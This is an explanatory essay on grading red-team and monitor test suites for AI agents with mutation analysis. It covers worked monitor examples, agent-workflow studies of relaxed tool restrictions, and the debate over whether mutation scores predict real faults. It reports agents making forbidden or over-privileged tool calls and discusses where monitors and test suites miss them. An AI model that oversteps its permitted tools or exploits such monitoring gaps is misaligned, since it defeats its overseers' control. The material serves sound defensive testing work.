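# Mutation analysis as a measure of how thorough red-team and monitor test suites for AI agents are

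## What a mutation score of an attack suite measures

Mutation analysis measures how good a set of software tests is. An engineer makes many copies of a working program, puts one small deliberate fault into each copy and runs the tests on all of them. The tests' grade is the share of faulty copies they detect. Jia and Harman's *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* traces the idea to a 1971 student paper by Richard Lipton, and lists later uses on network protocols and security policies as well as on program code. In 2026 several research groups applied mutation analysis to AI agents and to the software that keeps them in check.

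### Agents, monitors and attack suites

An agent is a language model that can use tools to act, for example to open files, make payments or run code. A monitor reads an agent's inputs or actions and flags or blocks whatever looks harmful. It can be a program, a second language model, or several such layers in a row. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, built their monitor as ordinary code. Every tool call must pass through a gate that removes any data the call's contract does not list, checks that the caller has authority for the action, and rejects outside services that fail the company's conditions.

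Companies test agents and monitors with red teams, which are people or programs that attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weak points. Their attack suite is a fixed set of test cases that testers can rerun after every change. It includes harmful cases and, ideally, some harmless ones. A test case for a monitor is typically a transcript of an agent's tool calls.

Testers usually report the attack success rate, or its complement, the share of attacks that the system blocked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats this rate as an estimate of a property of the system, namely how likely an attack is to succeed for a fixed choice of which harmful goals to sample, what the attacker may do and what counts as success. The attacks are the measuring instrument, so a block rate of 100 percent could come from a strong monitor facing hard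 attacks or a mediocre monitor facing easy ones. To learn something about the suite, testers have to keep the suite fixed and change the monitor.

### A monitor with four rules

Suppose a company lets an agent do office work and puts a monitor on its tool calls. The monitor has four written rules and flags any transcript that breaks at least one. The attack suite has twelve transcripts, three for each rule, and each breaks only that rule. The monitor flags all twelve, so its block rate is 100 percent.

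A mutant is a copy of the system under test with one small deliberate change, and a mutation operator is a method for producing mutants. Two operators are enough here, "delete one rule" and "weaken one rule". Applying each to four rules gives eight mutants.

| Rule | What the original flags | The three attacks | Weakened version | Result for the weakened version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment limit | Any payment above $1,000 | Payments of $8,000, $20,000 and $50,000 | Limit raised to $5,000 | Survives |
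| Outside file transfer | Any company file that leaves by email or upload | Two emails, one upload | Email only | The upload kills it |
| Backup deletion | Deletion of any backup file | Three deletions of the whole backup folder, hundreds of files each | Only deletions of more than ten files at once | Survives |
| Credential access | Reading or copying the password store | Three reads | Reading only | No test can kill it |

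A suite kills a mutant when at least one test tells the mutant apart from the original. Testers have to state in advance what counts as telling them apart, which is called the kill criterion. Here it is a different verdict, flag or no flag, on the same transcript. The suite kills all four deletion mutants, because the monitor misses three attacks each time a rule is deleted. It also kills the mutant with the weakened transfer rule, because the monitor no longer flags the upload. In total, the suite kills five mutants and three survive.

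Two of the survivors expose gaps in the suite. A test with a $3,000 payment would kill the weakened payment rule, and a test that deletes a single backup file would kill the weakened backup rule. The weakened credential rule, however, is an equivalent mutant, which means it behaves like the original on every input. This company's copying tool reads a file before copying it, so every transcript that copies the password store also reads it, and the mutant flags the same transcripts as the original.

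The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number that could be killed. Here it is 5/7, or 0.71. Dividing by all eight mutants would give 5/8, or 0.63, which lowers the score because of a mutant that no test could kill. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, makes the same correction for a small program that converts line endings. Its suite kills one of four mutants, but one of the other three is equivalent, so the score rises from 25 to 33 percent.

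Finding the equivalent mutants takes some thought even when the rules are this explicit. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, analysed the problem for decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and the actions that follow from them. Adding a condition to a rule changes nothing only if every input that satisfies the rest of the rule also satisfies the new condition. No algorithm can determine in general whether one condition always implies another, so a person has to decide the hard cases. Those decisions can also become outdated. If the company installs a copying tool that works without a separate read, the weakened credential rule is no longer equivalent and becomes another mutant that the suite fails to kill. Equivalence is even harder to judge for prompts written in ordinary language.

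The block rate and the mutation score can differ widely. If the suite is replaced with twelve payment attacks, all above $5,000, the monitor still flags twelve out of twelve, but the new suite kills only the mutant that lost its payment rule, for a score of 1/7, or 0.14. If the original suite is kept and a careless update removes the monitor's backup rule, the block rate drops to 9/12, or 75 percent, even though the tests are the same.

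Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, found a gap of this kind in a working system. Hill's verifier checks bundles of evidence behind published claims about AI agents and refuses inconsistent ones. It came with sixteen tampered bundles, in effect an attack suite, written to prove that it could refuse, and it handled them as intended. Hill then disabled the verifier's 112 refusal statements one at a time. The sixteen bundles killed 10 of the 112 mutants, a score of 0.09. The full test suite, including the bundles, killed 37, a score of 0.33. Sixteen bundles could kill at most sixteen mutants, however well Hill had written them, and the block rate would not have revealed that limit. The figures come from one verifier, measured by its own author, so they show that the gap can be wide but not how wide it usually is.

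### What coverage leaves out

The mutation score is an adequacy criterion, a rule for deciding whether a test suite is thorough enough. In *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, Zhu, Hall and May distinguish criteria used as stopping rules, which give a yes or no, from criteria used as measurements, which give a number between 0 and 1. A team can turn a measurement into a stopping rule by setting a threshold, for example by deciding to stop writing tests once the score reaches 0.9.

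The best-known measure of test adequacy is coverage, the share of a system's parts that the tests exercise. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) defines coverage for workflows in which several agents hand work to one another. It counts the agents, permitted tools, forbidden tools and handoffs that at least one test has exercised. For a forbidden tool, it requires positive evidence, such as a refusal or a blocked call in the log, because the absence of a call could mean that no test gave the agent a reason to make one. The paper also states that full coverage does not by itself guarantee that a workflow is correct or safe.

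A tester measures coverage by recording which parts of a program ran, and computes a mutation score by comparing the outputs of the original and its mutants, as Zhu and colleagues explain. The twelve transcripts set off all four of the monitor's rules, so rule coverage is 4/4, but the mutation score is 0.71 because setting off the payment rule with $8,000 doesn't show exactly where the limit is. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) calls coverage a weak proxy for fault detection and mutation analysis the stronger criterion.

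How much stronger depends on the mutation operators. Deletion alone adds little. To kill a mutant that lacks a statement, a test has to run that statement in the original, so a suite that kills every deletion mutant has full statement coverage, as *Fault-Based Testing* points out. On the four-rule monitor, deletion mutants alone would give a score of 4/4. Waghmare and Sufi likewise disabled five protections in their gate one at a time, with scripted requests in place of a real agent, and their 43 tests detected all five changes. They describe this as a selected set of mutations rather than an exhaustive score, which seems right, because a suite can detect the loss of a whole protection and still miss a protection that has become slightly too lax.

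A larger experiment shows what a wider range of operators brings out. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, used fourteen operators that removed handoffs, redirected tools, lifted restrictions or cleared an agent's instructions, and ran 1,084 mutants of ten workflows. Because a language model can behave differently from one run to the next, they ran each test three times and took a majority vote. They also scored every suite under three kill criteria:

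- a change in the set of tools called, restrictions hit or handoffs made;
- a change in the order of those steps, or in whether the agent completed the task or declined it;
- a successful tool call that the original workflow forbids.

A mutation score is hard to interpret without its kill criterion. A suite modelled on a developer's quick checks scored 0.717 under the criterion based on tools and handoffs, but only 0.559 under the one based on forbidden calls. To catch a forbidden call, a test has to push the agent towards making it, and ordinary checks do so only by chance. The criterion also changed the score's denominator, which is the number of mutants that could be killed. Of the same 1,084 mutants, 983 could be killed under the tools-and-handoffs criterion, 1,010 under order and outcome, and 177 under forbidden calls.

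In that study, a suite with a test for every agent, tool permission, restriction and handoff scored 1.000 throughout. This score was guaranteed, because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted a mutant as killable only if some test in that full suite killed it. They present the suite as a reference point for the others, and the informative result is how far the ordinary suites fall short of it.

By definition, a mutation score measures a suite against a particular set of mutants, so a score of 0.71 does not mean that the suite would catch 71 percent of the faults a real monitor might have. *Fault-Based Testing* states that a partial score supports that reading only if the mutants occur in the same proportions as real faults, an assumption it calls implausible. The score also misses absent rules, because an operator that edits existing rules cannot represent a rule that nobody wrote. The example monitor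 has no rule about an agent that changes its own permissions, so no mutant involves that behaviour and a suite could reach 1.00 without testing it. Hill encountered this problem with a verifier. Of four forgeries that Hill found by hand, three belonged to classes that surviving mutants had indicated, and the fourth exploited the absence of a check that the verifier had never contained.

### The mutant that flags everything

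A ninth mutant in the example could be a monitor that flags every transcript. It would be useless in practice, since it would stop the agent from doing even harmless things like buying printer paper. The twelve attacks cannot kill this mutant, because both it and the original monitor flag all twelve.

Adding more attacks of the same sort does not help the suite kill a mutant that flags everything. In the standard procedure that Jia and Harman describe, the suite must first pass on the original program, and testers repair the program if it does not. If the suite contains only attacks, passing means that the original flags every case, so the mutant agrees with it on all of them. The mutant is not equivalent to the original, because the two would differ on a $40 payment for paper. It therefore belongs in the denominator, and the score becomes 5/8. Adding one harmless transcript raises the score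 to 6/8, and adding the $3,000 payment and the single deleted backup file as well lets the suite kill all eight mutants.

The first attack in any suite kills the opposite mutant, a monitor that flags nothing. *Fault-Based Testing* does not call a mutant "useful" if nearly every test would kill it, because killing it is no sign of a good suite. The same objection applies to the ninth mutant once a suite has many harmless cases, so that mutant is useful for exposing suites that have none.

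In the experiment by Kahani and Bagherzadeh, the developer-style suite had the opposite bias. Under the criterion based on order and outcome, it killed 97 percent of the mutants that forbade an agent a tool it needed, because ordinary requests then failed, but only 28 percent of the mutants that silently removed a restriction. A suite needs ordinary requests to detect a system that has become too strict and attacks to detect one that has become too lax.

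### Mutating the monitor and mutating the attacks

The word "mutation" is also used for fuzzing, which produces no adequacy score. Fuzzers are programs that generate test inputs in bulk by altering existing ones, so a "mutant" in fuzzing is a test, whereas in mutation analysis it is a changed copy of the system under test. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) lists several fuzzers that vary known attack templates to create new attacks. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) uses a fuzzer to test for a harmless kind of failure, the misuse of stored memories. Its fuzzer changes the user's question or the agent's memory, one at a time, and can reuse a changed test as the starting point for the next round.

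Suppose a fuzzer turns the twelve transcripts into 1,200 by rewording their messages. If every payment stays above $5,000 and every backup attack still wipes the whole folder, the mutation score remains at 0.71. If the fuzzer also varies the amounts and produces a payment of $3,000, the score rises to 6/7, or 0.86. Mutating the attacks can improve a suite, but testers have to mutate the monitor or the agent's configuration to find out whether it did.

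Some methods plant changes in the material that a detector reads and measure the fraction it detects. This fraction looks like a mutation score, but it grades the detector rather than the test suite, much as a block rate does. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) plants defects in software design diagrams and counts how many a language-model judge reports. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) places generated credentials in varied surroundings and checks whether a scanner's rules still match them.

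Researchers have also graded test suites by changing things other than ordinary program code. Hill cites earlier work by Martin and Xie, who mutated access-control policies, the rules that decide who may open what. For agents, *AgentAssay* (2026) reports separate scores for changes to the prompt, the tools, the model and the context, so a tester can see which of them the suite covers poorly. In a neural-network monitor, a tester can change the weights, since there are no written rules to delete. Lyons and Ghanbari (2025), in *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering*, mutated small image classifiers by shifting a neuron's weights by a tenth, setting them to zero or reversing their sign. It is much less obvious how such a flaw would show up in a monitor's behaviour than how a missing payment rule would.

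### Two assumptions

Inferring that a suite that detects planted faults will also detect real ones requires two assumptions from DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward's *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978). The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write nearly correct programs, so a real fault is usually a small departure from a correct version. In a monitor, that would be a forgotten rule or a limit set too high. The coupling effect holds that tests that catch simple faults will often catch complex ones too. Experiments on ordinary programs support this for most faults but not all. Budd and colleagues proved a version of the coupling effect for decision tables in which no two rules lead to the same actions, so the proof does not cover a monitor whose rules all raise the same flag. *AgentAssay* derives a formal link between an agent suite's mutation score and its chance of detecting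 a real regression, but the derivation assumes the coupling effect.

How people interpret the score depends largely on how far they trust these assumptions outside ordinary software. Those who accept both can treat a high score as certification that an attack suite is thorough. More cautious readers use each surviving mutant to identify a missing test and expect the score itself to predict little. Sceptics hold that real attacks differ too much from small planted faults for any score based on those faults to measure readiness for real attacks.

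## The view that a high score shows a suite is thorough

Certifying a suite as thorough would require a list of everything that could go wrong, which nobody can write for most software. But a tester can write one for an agent's permissions. If a company runs three agents with two tools, it allows or forbids each of six agent-tool pairs. A tester can make one mutant for each forbidden pair by allowing that pair, then run the suite on every mutant. If the suite kills them all, each restriction has at least one test that would reveal its loss. The score then covers a whole class of faults, which makes permissions the best case for treating a high score as certification.

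Several research groups use the score in roughly this way. *AgentAssay* treats the fraction of killed mutants as a measure of test adequacy. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a system in which one language model writes an agent's prompt from a specification and another then writes faulty versions of it. Each faulty version must contain a mistake that a careless developer could make and must break a safety or correctness property. The paper takes a low score as a sign of a weak suite, since each surviving version is a failure that no test catches. That inference is fairly safe, but inferring a strong suite from a high score is harder to justify because it also requires the mutants to include the faults that matter.

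Testers of ordinary software have already applied mutation analysis to permissions. In *Model-Based Tests for Access Control Policies*, Pretschner, Mouelhi and Le Traon used a library system with rules about who may do what and when, such as a ban on borrowing books on holidays. One of their mutation operators turns a prohibition into a permission. Such a mutant can't be equivalent unless another rule in the policy is redundant, which largely removes the hardest part of computing a score, identifying equivalent mutants. They compared several ways of writing tests, using the same number of tests for each. Some of the strategies that built tests from the policy's rules killed considerably more mutants than random tests did, while the strategy that ignored the rules did about as well as random. A mutation score can therefore distinguish suites of the same size by how well they use the policy,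 as this view requires.

The view's main evidence on AI agents comes from the experiment by Kahani and Bagherzadeh, which includes the same kind of operator.

### The customer-service workflow

The running example is a sample program from OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. An airline's customers write to a triage agent, which has no tools and passes each conversation to one of two specialists. The FAQ agent can look up answers to common questions, and the seat-booking agent can change a passenger's seat. Both can hand the conversation back to triage.

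Kahani and Bagherzadeh represent a workflow like this as a graph whose nodes are agents and tools. A link between an agent and a tool is either a permission or a restriction, and a link between two agents is a handoff. The example has two permissions, four restrictions and four handoffs. While the workflow runs, a guard checks each tool call and blocks any that a restriction forbids, so it is the simplest kind of monitor.

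Each agent, permission, restriction and handoff is one item to test. The example has 13 items, and the ten workflows in the study have 403 in total. A language model writes one user message for each item. For a permission, the message asks for something that requires the tool. For a restriction, it tempts the agent to use the forbidden tool without naming it.

The fourteen mutation operators fall into four families, and together they produce 35 mutants of the customer-service workflow.

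| Family | What the operators do | Mutants in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Handoffs | Remove a handoff, redirect it, reverse it, or add a new one | 11 |
| Tools | Take away a permitted tool, replace it with another, make it fail, or rename it | 10 |
| Restrictions | Relax a restriction, remove a restriction, or forbid a tool that an agent needs | 10 |
| Agents and instructions | Remove an agent, swap two agents' instructions, or clear an agent's instructions | 4 |

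Relaxing a restriction and removing it have different effects. The workflow keeps one list of allowed pairs and another of forbidden pairs. Relaxing a restriction moves a pair from the forbidden list to the allowed list, so the agent can then use the tool. Removing a restriction only deletes the pair from the forbidden list, and the agent still cannot use the tool because the pair is not on the allowed list.

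### Three kill criteria on one workflow

The three kill criteria detect different changes in this workflow. Suppose a mutant lacks the handoff from triage to the FAQ agent. A customer's question about baggage then no longer produces a handoff or a lookup, so the mutant is killed under the tools-and-handoffs criterion.

If the lookup tool instead returns an error, the FAQ agent still receives the question and calls the tool, so the set of tools and handoffs may stay the same. But the agent now tells the customer that it cannot answer, which counts as a kill under the criterion based on order and outcome. Of the example's four mutants with a failing tool, the full set of tests could kill two under the first criterion and three under the second.

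The forbidden-call criterion applies, for example, when a mutant allows the FAQ agent to change seats. The suite kills this mutant if a test leads the agent to change a seat, even if the customer gets a good reply. The guard in the original workflow blocks every forbidden call, so a successful one can only come from the mutation. Random variation in the agent's behaviour therefore can't cause false kills under this criterion, although it can under the other two.

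### The scores

Kahani and Bagherzadeh generated 1,873 mutants and ran 1,084 of them, after capping the number per operator in each workflow. The agents ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, which also wrote the test messages. With three repeats of each test, the experiment took 29,601 runs.

They compared four suites. Three imitate common ways of testing agents, and the fourth contains a test for all 403 items.

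| Suite | What it tests | Tools and handoffs | Order and outcome | Forbidden calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-style | Agents within two handoffs of the start, and their permitted tools | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Task-success | Reaching each agent, plus one permitted tool per agent | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Random | A tenth of all items | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| Full | Every item | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

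The order of the suites is the same under all three criteria, but the three smaller suites do worst on forbidden calls. Of the 177 mutants in which some test could produce a forbidden call, the developer-style suite missed 78, the task-success suite 88 and the random suite 106. Under the tools-and-handoffs criterion, the developer-style suite scored 0.925 on faults in tools but 0.584 on faults in restrictions. A team that looked only at its overall score of 0.717 would not see that it was weaker on restrictions.

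Taken together, the three smaller suites detected removed restrictions less often than any other fault. Under the criterion based on order and outcome, they killed between 19 and 28 percent of these mutants. Kahani and Bagherzadeh give this figure prominence, but it does not measure how often suites miss an agent doing something forbidden. In their method, a tool stays unavailable after its restriction is removed, and none of the 126 mutants of this type produced a forbidden call. Their introduction nevertheless describes the removal as silently granting the FAQ agent a forbidden booking action. A test can detect only a side effect, such as a blocked attempt that no longer appears in the log. The figure is still useful because it shows that suites rarely detect the loss of a safeguard.

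Relaxed restrictions are the better measure of how well a suite catches agents that could make forbidden calls. They account for 116 of the 177 mutants that could make such a call. The other 61 come from redirected tools, where an agent loses a tool it should have and gains one it should not have. On relaxed restrictions, the smaller suites scored between 0.488 and 0.616 for order and outcome.

### Why ordinary requests miss a relaxed restriction

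Most faults take something away. If an agent loses a tool or a handoff, some customer's request fails, and so does any test that makes that request. A relaxed restriction adds an ability and leaves everything else working. If the FAQ agent becomes able to change seats, triage still sends a customer who wants a window seat to the seat-booking agent, which still changes the seat. The request never reaches the FAQ agent, so its new ability goes unused.

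To kill this mutant, a test has to put the FAQ agent in a situation where changing a seat looks like the natural next step. The developer-style and task-success suites are designed to check that permitted things work, so they contain no such test. They kill the mutant only if the FAQ agent happens to use its new tool during an ordinary conversation, which it sometimes did in the experiment. Kahani and Bagherzadeh point out that if a model never took a forbidden action unprompted, suites without restriction tests would score 0.000 on forbidden calls.

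The scores of 0.503 and 0.559 thus depend partly on how gpt-4.1-mini behaves. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) measured how often eleven models chose a more powerful tool when one with fewer privileges was enough. Most did so at a noticeable rate, but Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent. An agent built on one of these three models would probably attempt fewer forbidden calls, so the same ordinary tests would kill fewer mutants and the suite would look less thorough. Agents also turned to more powerful tools after repeated failures, so a test in which the permitted tool keeps failing might be a good way to reveal a relaxed restriction.

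An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests why a tester needs the mutant as well as the test. In their study of coverage, Kahani and Bagherzadeh left the restrictions in place and tried to tempt agents in the same ten workflows into forbidden calls, using up to five wordings of each message. The agents attempted the targeted call for only 23 of the 248 restrictions, and for none of the four in the customer-service workflow. Once the restrictions were relaxed, tests produced successful forbidden calls in 116 of 126 mutants. The two set-ups differ, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but the agents seem to have held back largely because they had been told in the workflow that the tool was off limits. A tester who saw only the first result might conclude that the agents would never misuse these tools, and that the restrictions therefore needed no tests.

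The random suite does not fully fit this explanation. Kahani and Bagherzadeh write that only the full suite includes tests for restrictions, but the random suite draws from all 403 items, of which 248 are restrictions. About six in ten of its tests should have encouraged an agent to use a forbidden tool. It still had the lowest score on forbidden calls, presumably because it contained only about 40 tests for ten workflows. So a suite can miss relaxed restrictions because it never tests for them or because it tests too few of them, and the study does not separate these causes.

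### Where the perfect score comes from

The full suite scored 1.000, but, as Kahani and Bagherzadeh acknowledge, their way of counting guarantees this score, because the denominator includes only mutants that the full suite kills. The suite would have scored 1.000 even if it had produced a forbidden call in just one mutant, so the score doesn't show that the suite is thorough.

This way of counting also hides whatever the full suite cannot detect. Ten of the 126 relaxed restrictions never led to a forbidden call in any test, so the forbidden-call score excludes them. These mutants may be harmless because the agent would never use those tools, or a more persuasive message might have led it to use them. The full suite is guaranteed to score 1.000 on relaxed restrictions because the score counts only mutants that some test detects. If all ten excluded mutants count as misses, the score falls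 to 116/126, or 0.92, which is still high.

The comparison with the smaller suites has a related problem. All four suites draw on the same 403 items and use the same method for writing and running tests, so the smaller suites are in effect subsets of the full one. A subset cannot kill a mutant that the full suite misses, so the full suite was bound to come first, and only the size of the gap was uncertain.

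A fairer test would decide which mutants count without using any of the suites being graded. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* comes close to this by first using a separate probe to check that each faulty prompt changes the agent's behaviour. In its experiments, 87 percent of the planned faults passed the check, and only those counted towards the score. Even the best available suite can then score below 1.000. But a fault that the probe fails to trigger still drops out of the denominator, as in the other study.

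The claim to cover a whole class of faults also needs qualifying. Under the cap on mutants, Kahani and Bagherzadeh relaxed every restriction in nine of the workflows but only ten of the 132 in the tenth. That workflow has twelve agents, twelve tools and more restrictions than all the others combined. A complete check requires more mutants in systems with more restrictions.

### Do the smaller suites resemble real ones?

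The task-success suite is much smaller than the other suite. It has at most two tests per agent, so no more than 98 in total against 403, and in the customer-service workflow it has five against thirteen. Larger suites kill more mutants almost regardless of how good their tests are, and researchers dispute how much a mutation score adds once size is held constant. Kahani and Bagherzadeh did not control for size by comparing 98 tests that include restrictions with 98 that do not. The experiment by Pretschner and colleagues had a control of this kind, which gives reason to expect that choosing tests by policy would still help, but the agent study does not show by how much.

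The smaller suites are also imitations, not the work of real developers. Kahani and Bagherzadeh call the task-success suite a structural proxy rather than an independently sourced benchmark. Suites written by real developers might be more or less careful than these.

Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, offers some evidence on real hand-written tests. Yadav took 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, and planted seven defects in the agent's configuration one at a time. The defects included a deleted policy clause, a missing tool and an instruction to transfer every customer to a human. The hand-written tasks detected none of them. A suite of 90 scenarios that a language model had generated from the policy detected only the forced transfers. In a smaller follow-up with a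 retail agent, hand-written tasks did detect forced transfers.

These numbers look even worse than those for the proxies, but part of the difference comes from the kill criterion. Yadav counted a defect as detected only if the whole suite's pass rate fell by more than ten percentage points and statistical noise could not explain the drop. When the agent lost its tool for cancelling reservations, it failed all three tasks that needed the tool and that it had previously passed. But its total rose from 25 to 27 passes out of 50 because it happened to do better on unrelated tasks. A tester who looked at those three tasks would have seen the fault, although the baseline agent was unreliable on them and repeated only one of its three successes in later runs. The pilot suggests that a real suite can contain the right test and still miss a fault because of how the team adds up the results.

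Yadav also held the number of tests constant. Suites of 30 routine requests detected none of the seven defects. Suites of 30 that mixed in edge cases and awkward but legitimate requests made 6 detections in 140 trials, five of them for the forced transfers. The effect is small and was found after the fact, but it is consistent with the argument about ordinary requests. None of the seven defects gave the agent a tool it had previously lacked, so the pilot provides no direct evidence about relaxed restrictions.

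### Developers' slips and attackers' inputs

A relaxed restriction is a mistake that a developer makes while editing a workflow. It might happen when a team merges two agents' settings, or gives an agent a tool temporarily for debugging and forgets to remove it. Kahani and Bagherzadeh derived their fault classes from agent code and issue reports, and permission faults do occur in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists user reports of coding agents whose built-in tools ran without the required approval, and of others that kept asking for approval after the user had switched it off. In these reports, the software apparently failed to apply a correctly written rule, whereas a relaxed restriction is an error in the rule itself, which the software then applies as written. The user sees much the same thing in both cases, but no operator in the study disables the guard that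 enforces the rule.

The study contains no real faults to compare with the planted ones. Kahani and Bagherzadeh rely on earlier research on conventional programs for the claim that mutation scores reflect the ability to find real faults. Their experiment shows how well four suites find planted faults, but not whether a higher-scoring team would have caught more of the faults it later made.

It contains no real attacks either. Attackers usually cannot edit the workflow, so they try to make an unchanged system misbehave through what the agent reads, such as a customer's message or a web page. Kahani and Bagherzadeh place attacks on a model's inputs under a different threat model, and describe the relaxing of restrictions as a test for a change that a developer introduced "rather than an attacker". Their full suite does contain messages that tempt agents towards forbidden tools, but only to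 show whether a restriction still exists. A mild temptation is enough for that, so a suite could kill every mutant that relaxes a restriction with polite requests and contain nothing like a determined attack.

Many of the restrictions also matter less than the word "forbidden" suggests. In all ten workflows, the restricted pairs are all the pairs that the workflow does not allow, and most of them keep specialists to their own jobs. In the coverage study by Kahani and Bagherzadeh, one violation was that a social-media agent turned to a web search outside its assigned tools. A missed restriction of that kind is a defect but would rarely be a disaster. The study gives it the same weight as a restriction on payments.

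### Permission faults that ordinary suites miss

The misses themselves hold up better than the perfect score. Because a mutant counts only if the full suite kills it, each one that a smaller suite missed comes with a known test that would have caught it. For forbidden calls, random behaviour cannot have produced that kill. The 78 mutants that the developer-style suite missed are therefore real gaps in that suite, whatever 0.559 may be worth as a grade. The study supports a short list of changes that a team should not expect its ordinary tests to reveal:

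- An agent gains a tool that the workflow used to forbid. Catching this takes a request that gives the agent a reason to use the tool, and each restriction needs its own.
- An edit replaces an agent's proper tool with one it should not have. The developer-style suite usually detected the swap, with a score of 0.961 for order and outcome, because it tried every permitted tool of the agents it covered. The task-success suite tried only one tool per agent and scored 0.649.
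- A restriction disappears while the tool remains unavailable. Nothing harmful happens yet, so a comparison of the old and new permission lists is a more reliable check than a conversation with the agent.

Faults that clear an agent's instructions belong with these, although they are not strictly permission faults. The smaller suites killed between 27 and 38 percent of the mutants with this fault. In many real systems, companies use the instructions to set limits that no guard enforces.

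A script can also test for the first two faults, using less compute because it needs no language model. It can send each forbidden call straight to the guard and check that the guard blocks it, much as Waghmare and Sufi did with their gate. This would take 248 calls for the ten workflows and would expose every relaxed restriction, without depending on how the agent happens to behave or on a well-chosen message. It would not show whether the agent would ever make a forbidden call, so a team still needs tests that try to induce one.

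## The view that surviving mutants help but the score predicts little

On the more cautious view of mutation analysis, testers should work through the surviving mutants and give the score little weight. A survivor points to a specific missing test, such as the $3,000 payment in the four-rule example. The score of 0.71 does not show which tests are missing and, on this view, poorly predicts how many real faults the suite would catch.

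Most of the evidence for this view comes from ordinary software, where researchers can check scores against large collections of real bugs.

### Scores and real faults in C and Java programs

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) asked in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* whether suites with higher scores are more likely to detect real faults. Earlier studies had reached conflicting results. One of them, by Just and colleagues (2014), reported a strong correlation but did not account for suite size. Larger suites tend to kill more mutants and detect more faults, so the score and fault detection could rise together even if killing mutants did nothing to reveal faults.

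The study used 420 faults that developers had fixed in nine open-source programs, four in C and five in Java. The main experiment covered 299 of them, 68 in C and 231 in Java, because the suites for the others took too long to run. A check using only developers' own tests added the remaining 121 Java faults and gave similar results.

For each fault, Papadakis and colleagues pooled the developers' tests with automatically generated ones. They drew 10,000 random suites, each containing up to 20 percent of the pool, and recorded each suite's mutation score and whether it detected the fault. They then drew another 10,000 suites at each of 20 fixed sizes, from 2.5 to 50 percent of the pool.

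When test suite size varied, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75, where 1 is a perfect relation and 0 is none. They fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20 when size was held constant. Papadakis and colleagues concluded that much of the apparent link was an effect of size.

The researchers blamed the remaining weak correlations on irrelevant mutants. They measured how closely the detection of each mutant matched the detection of the real fault, on a scale from 0 to 1. For half of the faults, at least one mutant reached 0.9, so good stand-ins often existed. But only about 1 percent of all mutants scored above 0.5. This is not very surprising, because a fault typically sits in a small part of a program with tens of thousands of lines, while the mutants are spread over all of it. Many of them may also resemble faults that nobody has found yet.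 Location doesn't fully explain the weak correlations, though. For ten of the C faults, the researchers kept only mutants in the faulty statements or in statements directly connected to them, and the correlations were still weak.

Killing more mutants can still make a suite better, especially near the top of the score range, even though a middling score is a poor guide to what the suite will catch. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top-scoring tenth of suites at each size with all suites of that size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top tenth were more likely to detect the fault, by an average of 11 percentage points in Java and 46 in C. For the top quarter, the gains were 8 and 18 points. There was no significant gain for 40 percent of the Java faults and 13 percent of the C faults.

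### The dispute over suite size

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, returned to the same 231 Java faults and rejected the practice of fixing suite size. They argue that developers write tests to check a new feature or reproduce a bug, not to reach exactly 500 tests, and don't draw them at random from a pool. The size of the suite is a by-product. When a developer adds a test to kill a mutant, the suite becomes larger and better at finding faults at the same time, so holding size constant removes part of the effect that the researchers wanted to measure.

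Papadakis and colleagues treated test suite size as a confounder, a separate cause that raises both the mutation score and fault detection. Chen and colleagues reply that the drop in correlation can't establish this, because it would also occur if size were an intermediate step between killing mutants and finding faults.

They also found a statistical problem. A mutation score can take many values, but a suite either detects a fault or doesn't, and this limits how high the correlation can go. If the scores follow a normal distribution and a share p of the suites detect the fault, the maximum is

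r_max = φ(z) / √(p(1 − p)),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and z is the point on it that has a share p of the area to one side. The maximum is 0.80 when half of the suites detect the fault, and 0.58 when 10 or 90 percent do. A perfect relation could therefore look like a moderate one.

Fixing the suite size often pushes p, the chance that a suite detects the fault, close to 0 or 1. If K of the N tests in a pool detect a fault, the chance that a random suite of n tests includes at least one of them is 1 − C(N − K, n)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b tests from a. For one fault in the Closure compiler, 23 of 6,068 tests detect it. A suite with a tenth of the pool has a 91 percent chance of detecting the fault, which limits the correlation to 0.56. The observed correlation was 0.31, which is weak on the usual scale but more than half of the maximum.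 At 11 of the 20 sizes in the earlier study, most faults had detection rates below 10 percent or above 90 percent.

Two other faults show how misleading the method can be. In a chart library, 42 percent of the tests in the pool detected one fault, so practically every suite caught it and the correlation at fixed sizes was zero. In another library, only one test detected the fault, and the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.70 at fixed sizes from 5 to 20 percent of the pool, but 0.39 when size varied. Chen and colleagues argue that if size were merely a confounder, fixing it should have weakened the correlation for every fault.

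This reply is convincing about the range of 0.05 to 0.20, which probably understates the link, but it doesn't show that the score is a good predictor. Papadakis and colleagues also fitted models that let suite size vary, and these predicted fault detection only moderately well from the score, the size or both together. Those models also used randomly drawn suites, so they don't settle how well the score predicts fault detection either.

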